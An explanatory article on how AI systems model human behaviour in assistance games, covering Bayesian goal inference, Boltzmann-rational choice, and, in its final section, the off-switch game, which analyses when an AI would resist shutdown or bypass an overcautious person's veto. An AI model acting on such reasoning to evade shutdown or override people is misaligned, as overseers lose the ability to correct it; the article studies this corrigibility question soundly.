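# Models of human behaviour in games between people and AI systems

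## Why does a game between a person and an AI need a model of the person?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what another party does. AI researchers use it to work out how a machine should act alongside a person, for instance when a robot helps someone assemble furniture or a coding assistant fills in the next lines of a program. Every such analysis contains a human model, a rule for how a person's preferences and beliefs produce actions. In one model, people always pick what is best for them, while in others they make random mistakes, think only a step or two ahead about the other player, or err in predictable directions. An AI system that plans with the wrong model will expect the wrong moves from the person and misread the moves it observes, so it may help with something the person does not want.

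### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A person and a robot must carry a sofa out of a room that has a wide door and a narrow one, and each sets off without waiting to see where the other is heading. The person and the robot are the players, and heading for a particular door is an action. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player. Here both get 10 if they meet at the wide door, 1 if they meet at the narrow door and 0 if they split up. (These are the payoffs of Hi-lo, a game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*.) A policy, or strategy, is a complete rule for choosing actions based on what the player has observed. A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given policy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing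 policy alone.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the person and the robot both head for the wide door, and another in which they both head for the narrow door, since a robot that expects the person at the narrow door gets 1 by going there too and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore needs to predict which door the person will choose. If it gives probability p to the person choosing the wide door, its expected payoff is 10p from the wide door and 1 − p from the narrow door, so the wide door is better whenever p exceeds 1/11. Most people would surely head for the wide door, but predicting this takes knowledge about people that the definition of equilibrium does not contain.

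The payoffs also depend on an assumption about what utility is. Since the 1950s, economists have usually followed Paul Samuelson in defining a person's utility as whatever her choices suggest she consistently acts to bring about. On this definition people maximise their utility by construction, and a theorist can apply the idea to bees and firms as easily as to people. But it is a poor fit for a machine that is supposed to help. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. To help the smoker, an AI needs a notion of preference that allows for people failing to act on their preferences, and some account of how that happens.

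### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game that most of this work now uses. The game shares the paper's name but is now more commonly called an "assistance game". The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function (a numerical description of what they want) from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A robot that watched its owner make coffee in the morning and adopted the inferred reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, whereas the owner would rather it wanted the owner to have coffee. The owner also has reason to do more than make coffee efficiently while the robot watches, because an efficient demonstration doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do about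 a pot left on the heat.

In an assistance game, the person and the AI share one payoff. The game starts with a random state of the world s and a random parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person observes θ but the AI does not, although both know the prior distribution P(θ). At each step, the person takes an action a_H and the AI takes an action a_R. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to a new state. Since the reward depends on θ, the AI gains by learning it and the person gains by revealing it, even though the objective does not explicitly reward teaching or learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies rounds in which each player moves once. The person sees θ and acts, then the AI sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. Even in this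 simple case, the person's action both earns reward and signals θ, and the best action for one purpose may be a bad one for the other.

Suppose the AI sees the person take action a in state s. Write π_H(a | s; θ) for the probability that a person who wants θ takes that action. This function is the human model. Bayes' rule then gives the AI's new belief:

$$P(\theta \mid a, s) = \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s;\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a \mid s;\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

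The AI multiplies the probability of each candidate goal by the probability of the action given that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The denominator is the probability the AI gave to this action before the person took it, so it is also the AI's forecast. The AI therefore uses the human model π_H both to predict what the person will do, by varying the action for a fixed goal, and to infer what the person wants, by comparing how probable the observed action is under each goal. In the second use, π_H is called a likelihood.

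*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) handles the two uses in separate parts of one system. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without access to the plan, and it chooses moves by simulating what would follow from each. One output of its neural network estimates the goal, block by block, and another estimates the player's next action. The assistant uses the goal estimate to score a move and the action estimate to predict the state that follows. The network learns both estimates from practice games with a simulated player, so a flaw in that player's behaviour can make both wrong.

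An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person and a robot make office supplies, shows clearly how much the robot's choice depends on π_H. The person puts weight θ, between 0 and 1, on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose that in the robot's human model people make two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3. The average over that range is 1/6, and the robot does best by acting as if θ were 1/6, so it makes 90 staples.

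A person who maximises the value of her own two items and ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. At θ = 0.49 she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. Had she made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each and the total would have been 51. A person who understands the robot will therefore give up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Neither person is making a mistake, but one paperclip and one staple imply that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person ignores the robot, and only that it is near 0.5 if she takes the robot into account.

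Solving the game and reading the person's policy off the solution does not remove the need for a model of the person. Optimal pairs of policies are Nash equilibria, as Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, but a game can have several, because the players can settle on different ways to coordinate or communicate. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) makes a similar point about teaching, where two human actions may go with two robot interpretations and each pairing can be stable. In addition, a designer can program only one of the players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method for finding an optimal pair treats both as programmable, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". The solution of the game is therefore itself a demanding model of the person, in which she works out her half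 of a joint optimum and trusts the robot to supply the other half.

### One detour, several readings

Evans and colleagues describe a walker, Beth, who takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian café. She may like long walks, or she may have taken a wrong turning. Evans and colleagues suggest instead that she avoids the short route because it passes a doughnut shop and she knows she tends to overvalue immediate pleasures. If a robot is following her, she may also be trying to show it something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulated navigation task in which a demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account visited both rewarding areas, and the robot learned the reward function more accurately as a result.

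Suppose Beth takes a detour to a café, and the shorter route passes a doughnut shop. The AI begins with probability 0.9 that she just wants the café and 0.1 that she wants a long walk. If its model of people allows no errors and no temptation, someone who just wants the café would never take the detour, so the AI becomes certain that Beth wants a long walk. If the model includes a one-in-ten chance of taking the wrong route, the detour has probability 0.1 under the first goal and 0.9 under the second, and the AI ends at even odds. If the model instead has people like Beth avoiding temptation, so that they take the detour nine times in ten even when they just want the café, the detour is equally likely under both goals and the AI should keep its original probabilities. It should also keep them after a signal that Beth would have sent whichever goal she had. An AI that concludes Beth likes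 walking will suggest more long routes, while one that concludes she made a mistake will point out the short cut, which would be unhelpful if she is avoiding the doughnuts.

People make these distinctions readily. Evans and colleagues asked 120 subjects to rate explanations for such routes, after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. Subjects who saw the detour rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation, above a liking for long walks. But they also had the earlier episodes as evidence, and a single route is not enough to distinguish what Beth wants from how she chooses.

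### The perfectly rational person

The natural benchmark is a person who never errs. She always takes the best action for her goal and, if several are tied, chooses among them with equal probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the AI's belief after it observes her action. The AI assigns probability zero to every goal for which that action was not optimal. It then divides the prior probability of each remaining goal by the number of actions that were optimal for that goal, and rescales the results to sum to one.

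If an AI assumes that a person always acts optimally, a single mistake can make it permanently rule out her true goal. Suppose she wants to reach the café but turns left where every best route goes right. The AI's model gives that turn probability zero under her true goal, so Bayes' rule reduces the probability of that goal to zero. Later correct turns can't raise it again, because each update multiplies the current probability, which is already zero. If the turn was optimal for none of the candidate goals, the denominator in Bayes' rule is also zero and the result is undefined.

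Real players fall far short of maximising reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated builders to maximise reward, or come close to it, and compared them with people building the same kind of Minecraft houses. After five minutes, the simulated builders had finished 96 and 97 per cent of the structure, while the human subjects had finished 42 per cent. The two were also by far the worst of eight human models at predicting a person's next action. The recordings came from only five people, but the small sample is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

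The benchmark can leave the AI short of evidence even when the person makes no mistakes. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot build one of two Tetris-like shapes, and the robot models the person as an expert who ignores it. At one point, the shape the person wants requires the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore has probability 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the other. If the robot initially gave the true goal probability 0.3, seeing a block at the side raises this only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, and the robot goes on to finish the wrong shape. A block on top would be evidence for the wrong shape, so the person has no move that gets her what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose changing the human model so that the robot assumes the person chooses blocks partly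 to show it her goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a related effect in their navigation task, where they varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same best path. The teachers were simulated, so the experiment measures how the robot's assumption affects its performance and leaves open how real people teach.

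Researchers choose among four kinds of assumption about how the person acts. Perfect rationality, in which the person always takes a best action, is still used as a benchmark and as the limit that other models approach. Noisy choice gives every action some chance but better actions a higher one, usually through Boltzmann rationality, where an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve assistance games without requiring the person to be perfectly rational. Limited reasoning, or level-k, stops the regress of "she thinks that I think" after a few steps. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), for example, a level-0 human plans as if the robot contributed nothing, and a level-1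 robot plays its best response to that human. Systematic bias gives the person's errors a direction, like the pull of the doughnut shop. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI has to keep estimating the person's cognitive limits to predict her next action and judge whether its help justifies interrupting her.

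## What does it mean to assume that a person is Boltzmann-rational?

A Boltzmann-rational person may take any action open to her, but she takes better ones more often. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the value of action a in state s to a person who wants θ, counting both the immediate reward and what she can expect afterwards. The human model is then

$$\pi_H(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

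This formula is called the softmax. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe it in *Human irrationality* as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. When two options differ in value by Δ, the person chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). If Δ = 1, that probability is 73 per cent at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 2. At β = 0, she is equally likely to choose either option. Perfect rationality is the limit as β goes to infinity, where she always takes the best action and chooses with equal probability among any that tie for best.

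Only differences in value between options affect the predicted behaviour, and the meaning of β depends on the unit of value. If a researcher multiplies every reward by ten and divides β by ten, the predictions stay the same. A β of 2 in one experiment therefore can't be compared with a β of 2 in another unless both measure value on the same scale.

Softmax also removes the worst flaw of the perfectly rational model, in which one wrong turn permanently rules out the person's true goal. Suppose that turning left gives her 2 less utility than turning right if she wants the café, and 2 more if she wants something else. At β = 1, a left turn has probability 0.12 under the first goal and 0.88 under the second, so it divides the odds of the café by about 7.4. A later, equally informative turn towards the café multiplies the odds by 7.4 and cancels the mistake. At β = 5 the factor is about 22,000,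 so an AI that assumes too high a β will treat a mistake as much stronger evidence about her goal than it is.

### Three routes to the formula

The oldest derivation starts from a rule about odds. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. A diner who picks soup over salad two times to one keeps that ratio when fish joins the menu. It follows that every option has a positive number v, and that she picks each option with probability v divided by the sum of all the v's. (Take any option as the yardstick and let v be the odds of each option against it.)

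Luce's axiom doesn't specify how v depends on reward. Softmax also assumes that v is an exponential function of reward, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*. One way to motivate this assumption is to require that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their rewards. A difference of 2 is two steps of 1, so its odds must be the square of the odds for a difference of 1. An exponential is the natural function that behaves this way for differences of every size.

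The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the option that looks best to her at the time. Her estimate of each option's value includes a random error, and the errors follow an extreme value distribution, as Ortega and Braun (2012) note in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic curve, so the better option looks better with probability exactly 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/β, so a high β means little noise. Normally distributed errors would give a similar curve but not this formula.

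An economist may interpret this noise as things the person cares about that the observer cannot see, such as a friend who lives along one of the routes, rather than as error. The formula is the same under both interpretations, but an AI meant to correct her mistakes needs to know whether the noise represents mistakes or unseen preferences.

Ortega and Braun's own derivation treats imprecise choice as the price of limited thinking. The person starts with habitual probabilities p₀ and can move away from them, but moving costs effort. She chooses the probabilities p that maximise

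$$\sum_a p(a)\left[\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}\right]$$

where U(a) is the value of option a and the logarithm, averaged over her choices, measures how far p has moved from p₀. The solution is p(a) proportional to p₀(a)e^(βU(a)), which is softmax when p₀ is uniform. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, she starts out indifferent, and β = 1. Flipping a coin earns 0.5 and costs nothing. Always choosing the better option earns 1 but costs 0.69, which leaves 0.31. Choosing it 73 per cent of the time earns 0.73, costs 0.11 and leaves 0.62, and no other probability does better.

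Ortega and Braun argue that a person with limited resources doesn't reason about those limits, which would be harder than simply looking for the best option. She searches at random until her resources run out, and an observer summarises the result as a probability distribution. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest. Each further draw adds less than the one before, and in one of their examples, where each draw carries a small penalty, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. On this reading, β stands for how much searching the person can do, so we would expect it to fall when she is rushed.

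AI models usually leave out the habitual probabilities, p₀, although these can change what an observer infers about a person's preferences. If a person's habitual probability of turning left is 0.9, but turning right is better by 1, then at β = 1 she turns right only 23 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a uniform p₀ expects 73 per cent, and will probably conclude that she prefers the left.

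### From single choices to whole paths

Softmax entered inverse reinforcement learning largely through an argument about what an observer can justifiably infer from behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. Many reward functions explain any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. An earlier method required the learned behaviour to match the drivers' average feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, but many distributions over routes match those averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, because it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. Under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The derivation assumes nothing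 about psychology, although the result has the same form as a model of a noisy person choosing among whole routes.

This differs from a softmax over single actions. In an example from the same paper, three equally good paths lead from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. A softmax over paths gives each path a probability of one third. An action-based softmax, which values each turn by the best route that follows it, splits the probability evenly at the first junction and then splits one half again, so the paths get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues object that paths of equal reward should not differ in probability because of where they branch, and that the action-based model may not make the best path the most probable. But a driver who decides one junction at a time might well behave as the action-based model predicts.

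They tested both on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3 per cent for the action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The advantage over the action model is statistically significant but small, so most of the path model's accuracy does not depend on this choice.

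The two versions agree if the person values each junction using soft value iteration, a method described in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). At β = 1, the method sets the value of a state to the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its actions' values. In the three-path example, the junction with two onward paths is then worth log 2 more than the single path. The person is therefore twice as likely to turn towards the junction as to take the single path, and each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

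The term "Boltzmann-rational" can also cover models in which the person values the future differently. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes a person who expects to act perfectly after the current step from one who allows for her own later errors. If the next junction offers options worth 3 and 0, at β = 1 the first person values the junction at 3 and the second at 2.86. Soft value iteration gives it a value of 3.05, because it adds a bonus for keeping choices random.

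The choice between a softmax over actions and one over paths matters more when outcomes depend on chance. In another example, which Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, a traveller can reach a goal by a safe route or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. A softmax over paths, weighted by the chance of each outcome, gives the lucky shortcut half the weight of the safe route and the unlucky one almost none. Without discounting, it therefore predicts that a third of travellers take the shortcut and that practically all of them are lucky, as if travellers could choose their luck. Maximum causal entropy, the later version of the method, avoids this by making each action depend only on what the person knows when she acts. It is still in use; for example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning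 for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large numbers of players.

### What the formula commits one to

A Boltzmann-rational person rarely makes large errors when she has few options. With two options and β = 1, she picks one that is worse by 1 about 27 per cent of the time, one that is worse by 5 about 0.7 per cent of the time, and one that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 choices. How hard the error is to notice makes no difference. She is as likely to choose a pension plan with a hidden fee as a restaurant with a bad smell if each is worse than the alternative by the same amount. Errors can still be common when there are many bad options. If one good option competes with a hundred others that are each worse by 3, she picks the good one only 17 per cent of the time.

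Her errors are also independent. In the action-based version, a mistake yesterday does not make her more likely to repeat it today. Suppose that on ten mornings in a row she takes a turning whose value to her is 2 lower than the alternative's. At β = 1, the model gives this a probability of less than one in a billion, so an AI that uses the model will conclude that she likes the turning, even though she could have misread the map and made the same mistake each morning.

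The most criticized part of Boltzmann-rationality is the assumption Luce started from, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Boltzmann-rationality always satisfies it for a single choice between options of fixed value, because dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator and leaves e^(β(Q(a) − Q(b))), which contains no third option. Cundy and Filan mistakenly list it among the principles that Boltzmann-rationality violates. People do violate it, as their choices among similar options show.

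### Copies of the same option

If two equally good routes lead to a goal, softmax gives each a probability of one half. If we then count the left and right pavements of one street as separate routes, each of the three routes gets one third, because the odds between any two must stay even. That street now gets two thirds in total, even though the person has no new reason to prefer it.

A modeller could avoid this by merging the copies, but it is often unclear what counts as a copy. A robot arm can move a cup across a table along a continuum of paths, some of which differ by a millimetre, and there may be many more paths through open space than through a narrow gap. A softmax over paths then favours open space simply because it contains more of them. The three-path example has the same weakness: if the two paths that separate late are nearly identical, the equal thirds that Ziebart and colleagues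 defend look like the pavement mistake, and the action-based split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent looks better.

Bobu and colleagues proposed dividing each path's weight by the number of similar paths around it. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), gives a path ξ with reward R(ξ) the probability density

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

where s measures how similar two paths are in the features the robot tracks. If s is 1 for identical routes and 0 for unrelated ones, each pavement has its weight halved. The probabilities become one half for the other street and one quarter for each pavement, as they should.

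The researchers tested the idea online by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 people had two more routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the first. Softmax predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5. In the experiment, 41 per cent went left, which is significantly different from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, a sample of 37 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of the extra routes, and choosing a line on a screen is quite different from choosing how to walk.

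LESS changes what a robot infers from demonstrations as well as what it predicts. With plain softmax, the robot learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. In a study where 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, LESS gave more consistent inferences from single demonstrations on two of three tasks, at least when the robot compared each demonstration with a small sample of alternatives. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax gave more consistent inferences, though this doesn't show that they were more accurate. LESS also depends on the robot having the right features for judging similarity.

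The modeller still has to decide which options the person is choosing between. Cundy and Filan point out that someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle. They apply softmax to familiar routines, such as taking a taxi, as well as to single steps, so that a taxi ride doesn't count as evidence that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

### Reading a low β as a warning

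Most of these models fix β in advance. Some robots instead estimate it as they observe a person, and treat it as a measure of how reliable their model of that person is. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced this interpretation of β in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. A person whose movements look random under the model may be acting sensibly for reasons the model leaves out.

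The robot keeps a probability for each of a few values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose β is either 2 or 0, with equal probability, and one of two actions is better by 1 according to the robot's model. If the person takes the worse action, the probability that β is 2 falls from 50 to 19 per cent. If she takes the better one, it rises only to 64 per cent. After she takes the worse action once, the robot's estimate of the probability that she will take the better action next time falls from 69 to 57 per cent. The robot then has to plan for a wider range of movements, so it leaves her more room.

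Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter crossing the same room. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, estimating β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill the robot did not know about, the robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. Because the walks were replayed, the people could not react to the quadcopter, and the method also assumes that people do not react to the robot.

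*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to drivers who do react. The robot car jointly estimates β and whether the other driver is leading or following. While β stays high, the car ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under its model. If β falls for both roles, it goes back to guarding against anything the other car could physically do. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) likewise treats an action to which the robot's model gave a low probability as a sign that the model has missed part of what the person intends.

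Slow computation used to limit such methods to slow robots and one or two people. The method in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) updates its estimates of β and the person's destination together and produces predictions 125 times a second, fast enough for a robot to move among several people. It helps to estimate the two together because a shopper who turns away from the milk may be heading for the bread or may have stopped to look at her phone.

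A low β is a limited warning because it widens the robot's forecast without redirecting it. If a person is walking briskly to a door that is missing from the robot's model, the robot will predict that she might go anywhere, even though her path is easy to predict. A low β also doesn't show whether the person is clumsy, is avoiding an obstacle the robot hasn't detected, or has a goal the model leaves out. This may not matter much for avoiding collisions, since giving her more room is sensible in all three cases. It matters more when the robot is learning what she wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot can track its uncertainty about which goal is right without ever checking whether any of them is. The robot arm in that work measures how well its best explanations fit a person's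 push or demonstration, and uses the result to decide how much to learn from it.

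## How does assumed human error change what a helpful AI should do?

A robot that expects people to behave erratically can give them more room. If it can also ask permission, it has to decide whether asking is worthwhile, because a person who makes mistakes may veto a good plan or approve a bad one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to a game with one plan and one question, in order to study when an AI would let people switch it off. An AI that is sure of its objective has a reason to resist, since it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. But if it is trying to satisfy a person and is unsure what she wants, it may have a reason not to disable the switch.

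### The value of waiting

The AI has a plan that would be worth U to the person. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can carry out the plan without consulting her, shut itself down, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff, which is U if the plan is carried out and 0 if it isn't.

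Let π(U) be the probability that she approves a plan worth U. This function is the human model. Waiting earns U if she approves and nothing if she doesn't, so its expected value is E[π(U)U]. Without her, the AI would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and shutting down, worth 0. The value of waiting is the difference:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

A rational person approves the plan if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the AI off, so π(U)U is the larger of U and 0. Its expectation is at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. Δ is strictly positive if the AI gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, because waiting is better than acting when the plan is bad and better than shutting down when it is good. This means that even an AI that is 99.9 per cent sure its plan is good gains a little by asking.

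The proof needs her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, π would be a constant c and waiting would be worth cE[U]. That lies between 0 and E[U], so the AI would do at least as well by deciding for itself. The AI must also be uncertain about U to gain from waiting. If it already knows U and she sometimes errs, waiting can only reduce the expected value, since she may veto a plan it knows to be good or approve one it knows to be bad.

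### How many mistakes are too many?

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the AI thinks it is good with probability 0.6. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. The person judges wrongly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 6(1 − q) − 4q, or 6 − 10q. The AI should wait if q is below 0.4. If the AI thinks the plan is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10q, so it should wait only if q is below 0.1.

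In both cases the limit equals the AI's own chance of being wrong. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the AI should defer exactly when the person is less likely to err than it is. An AI will therefore defer less to the same person as it gets better at predicting what she wants, even though her judgement is no worse.

The larger the potential loss, the more human error an AI should tolerate before it acts without waiting for the person's decision. Suppose a good plan gains 10, a bad one loses 50, and the AI is 90 per cent sure its plan is good. It expects 4 from acting and 9 − 14q from waiting, where q is the person's error rate. It should therefore wait if the person errs less than about 36 per cent of the time.

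The direction of the mistakes matters as well. Go back to stakes of 10 each way and a probability of 0.6, and take a person who never approves a bad plan but vetoes some good ones. The AI should consult her unless she vetoes more than two thirds of the good plans. If she instead approves every good plan and some of the bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting, because her worst mistake is to permit what the AI would have done anyway. An AI that would otherwise act therefore has a reason to bypass an overcautious person but none to bypass a credulous one. (An AI with other aims might exploit a credulous person's trust, but here the two share a payoff.)

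All of this requires only error rates, and softmax is one way to get them. With stakes of 10 each way, the error rate q is below 0.4 when β is above 0.04, and below 0.1 when β is above 0.22.

### Normal beliefs and a softmax person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the case in which the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person approves with softmax probability. Early papers on this game divide by β where most others multiply, so in them 0 stands for perfect choice and infinity for random choice. With β in its usual sense, π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−βU)). The value of waiting is then

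$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π′ measures how steeply her approval rises with the value of the plan, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if her vetoes had nothing to do with U. The first is what it gains because they do.

When U is normally distributed, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], and subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives the formula. The formula holds for any smooth π, so it depends on the belief being normal and not on softmax. It also shows that waiting can be worthwhile only if, on average, she is more likely to approve better plans.

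If the person's choices follow a softmax rule, the condition for waiting simplifies to β > 2|μ|/σ². When μ is positive, the AI believes the odds that a plan is worth u rather than −u are e^(2μu/σ²), for any u > 0. The odds that the person judges such a plan correctly are e^(βu). These odds are higher whenever β exceeds 2μ/σ², whatever the size of u, so the AI is again deferring to whoever is more likely to be right. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, it waits if β is above 2. Doubling σ lowers the limit to 0.5, and if μ = 0 it waits for anyone whose choices are better than random.

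This limit depends on softmax, which makes serious errors very rare when there are only two options. An AI that assumes softmax will therefore trust her most when the stakes are highest. If her error rate were the same at all stakes, multiplying both the gain and the loss by ten would not change the limit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They treat the toddler as a softmax chooser whose decisions are close to random, but softmax fits this example badly. The same child may choose quite sensibly between two snacks, and a single β can't describe someone who makes small decisions well but large ones very badly.

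Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the effect of making an AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which a designer might do to encourage it to defer. The AI received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but the customer got the most value when the AI was exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule implied. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from.

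### Errors of other shapes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered both the normally distributed belief and softmax unrealistic, and wanted every player in the game to be rational. Instead of a person who chooses correctly with probability r, they modelled a rational person who has the true utility function with probability r and its exact negative otherwise. With only two options, maximising the negative means picking the wrong one, so this person makes each choice with the same probability as the original.

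On their analysis the AI needs just five numbers. These are the probability p₊ that the plan is good, the average value e₊ of a good plan, the average value e₋ of a bad plan (a negative number), and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she judges good and bad plans correctly. Waiting is then worth

$$p_+\,r_+\,e_+ + (1-p_+)(1-r_-)\,e_-$$

(The theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but its proof uses the correct term.) The example with stakes of 10 each way is a special case.

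The result is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim, because five numbers are enough only if her chance of error doesn't depend on how good or how bad the plan is. Suppose good plans are worth 1 or 9 with equal probability, and she vetoes half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 9. She approves 75 per cent of good plans, and the average value of a good plan is 5, so the formula gives 3.75 per good plan. The true figure is 4.75, because she approves every plan worth 9. A person modelled by softmax also errs mostly on plans that matter little, so the formula undervalues asking her.

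Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility. They also point out that the AI in this version never learns her preferences, which is a real omission. The first objection seems to me a matter of presentation when there are only two options, since the minimiser is only a way to produce an error rate. With three or more options it would matter, because people who make a mistake seldom pick the worst one.

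### An AI that learns before it asks

In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the person first sends the AI a set of her choices between pairs of options. In their example, she compares risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. The AI estimates her utility function and the uncertainty of that estimate, then decides whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the old one or ask her. Her choices contain normally distributed noise, rather than the Gumbel noise that a softmax model would require.

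The pattern of results is the same as in the original game, so softmax is not essential to it. Asking is always optimal if she is rational and the AI is uncertain, and never optimal if she is noisy and the AI is certain. If she is noisy and the AI is uncertain, whether asking is optimal depends on how noisy she is and how uncertain the AI is.

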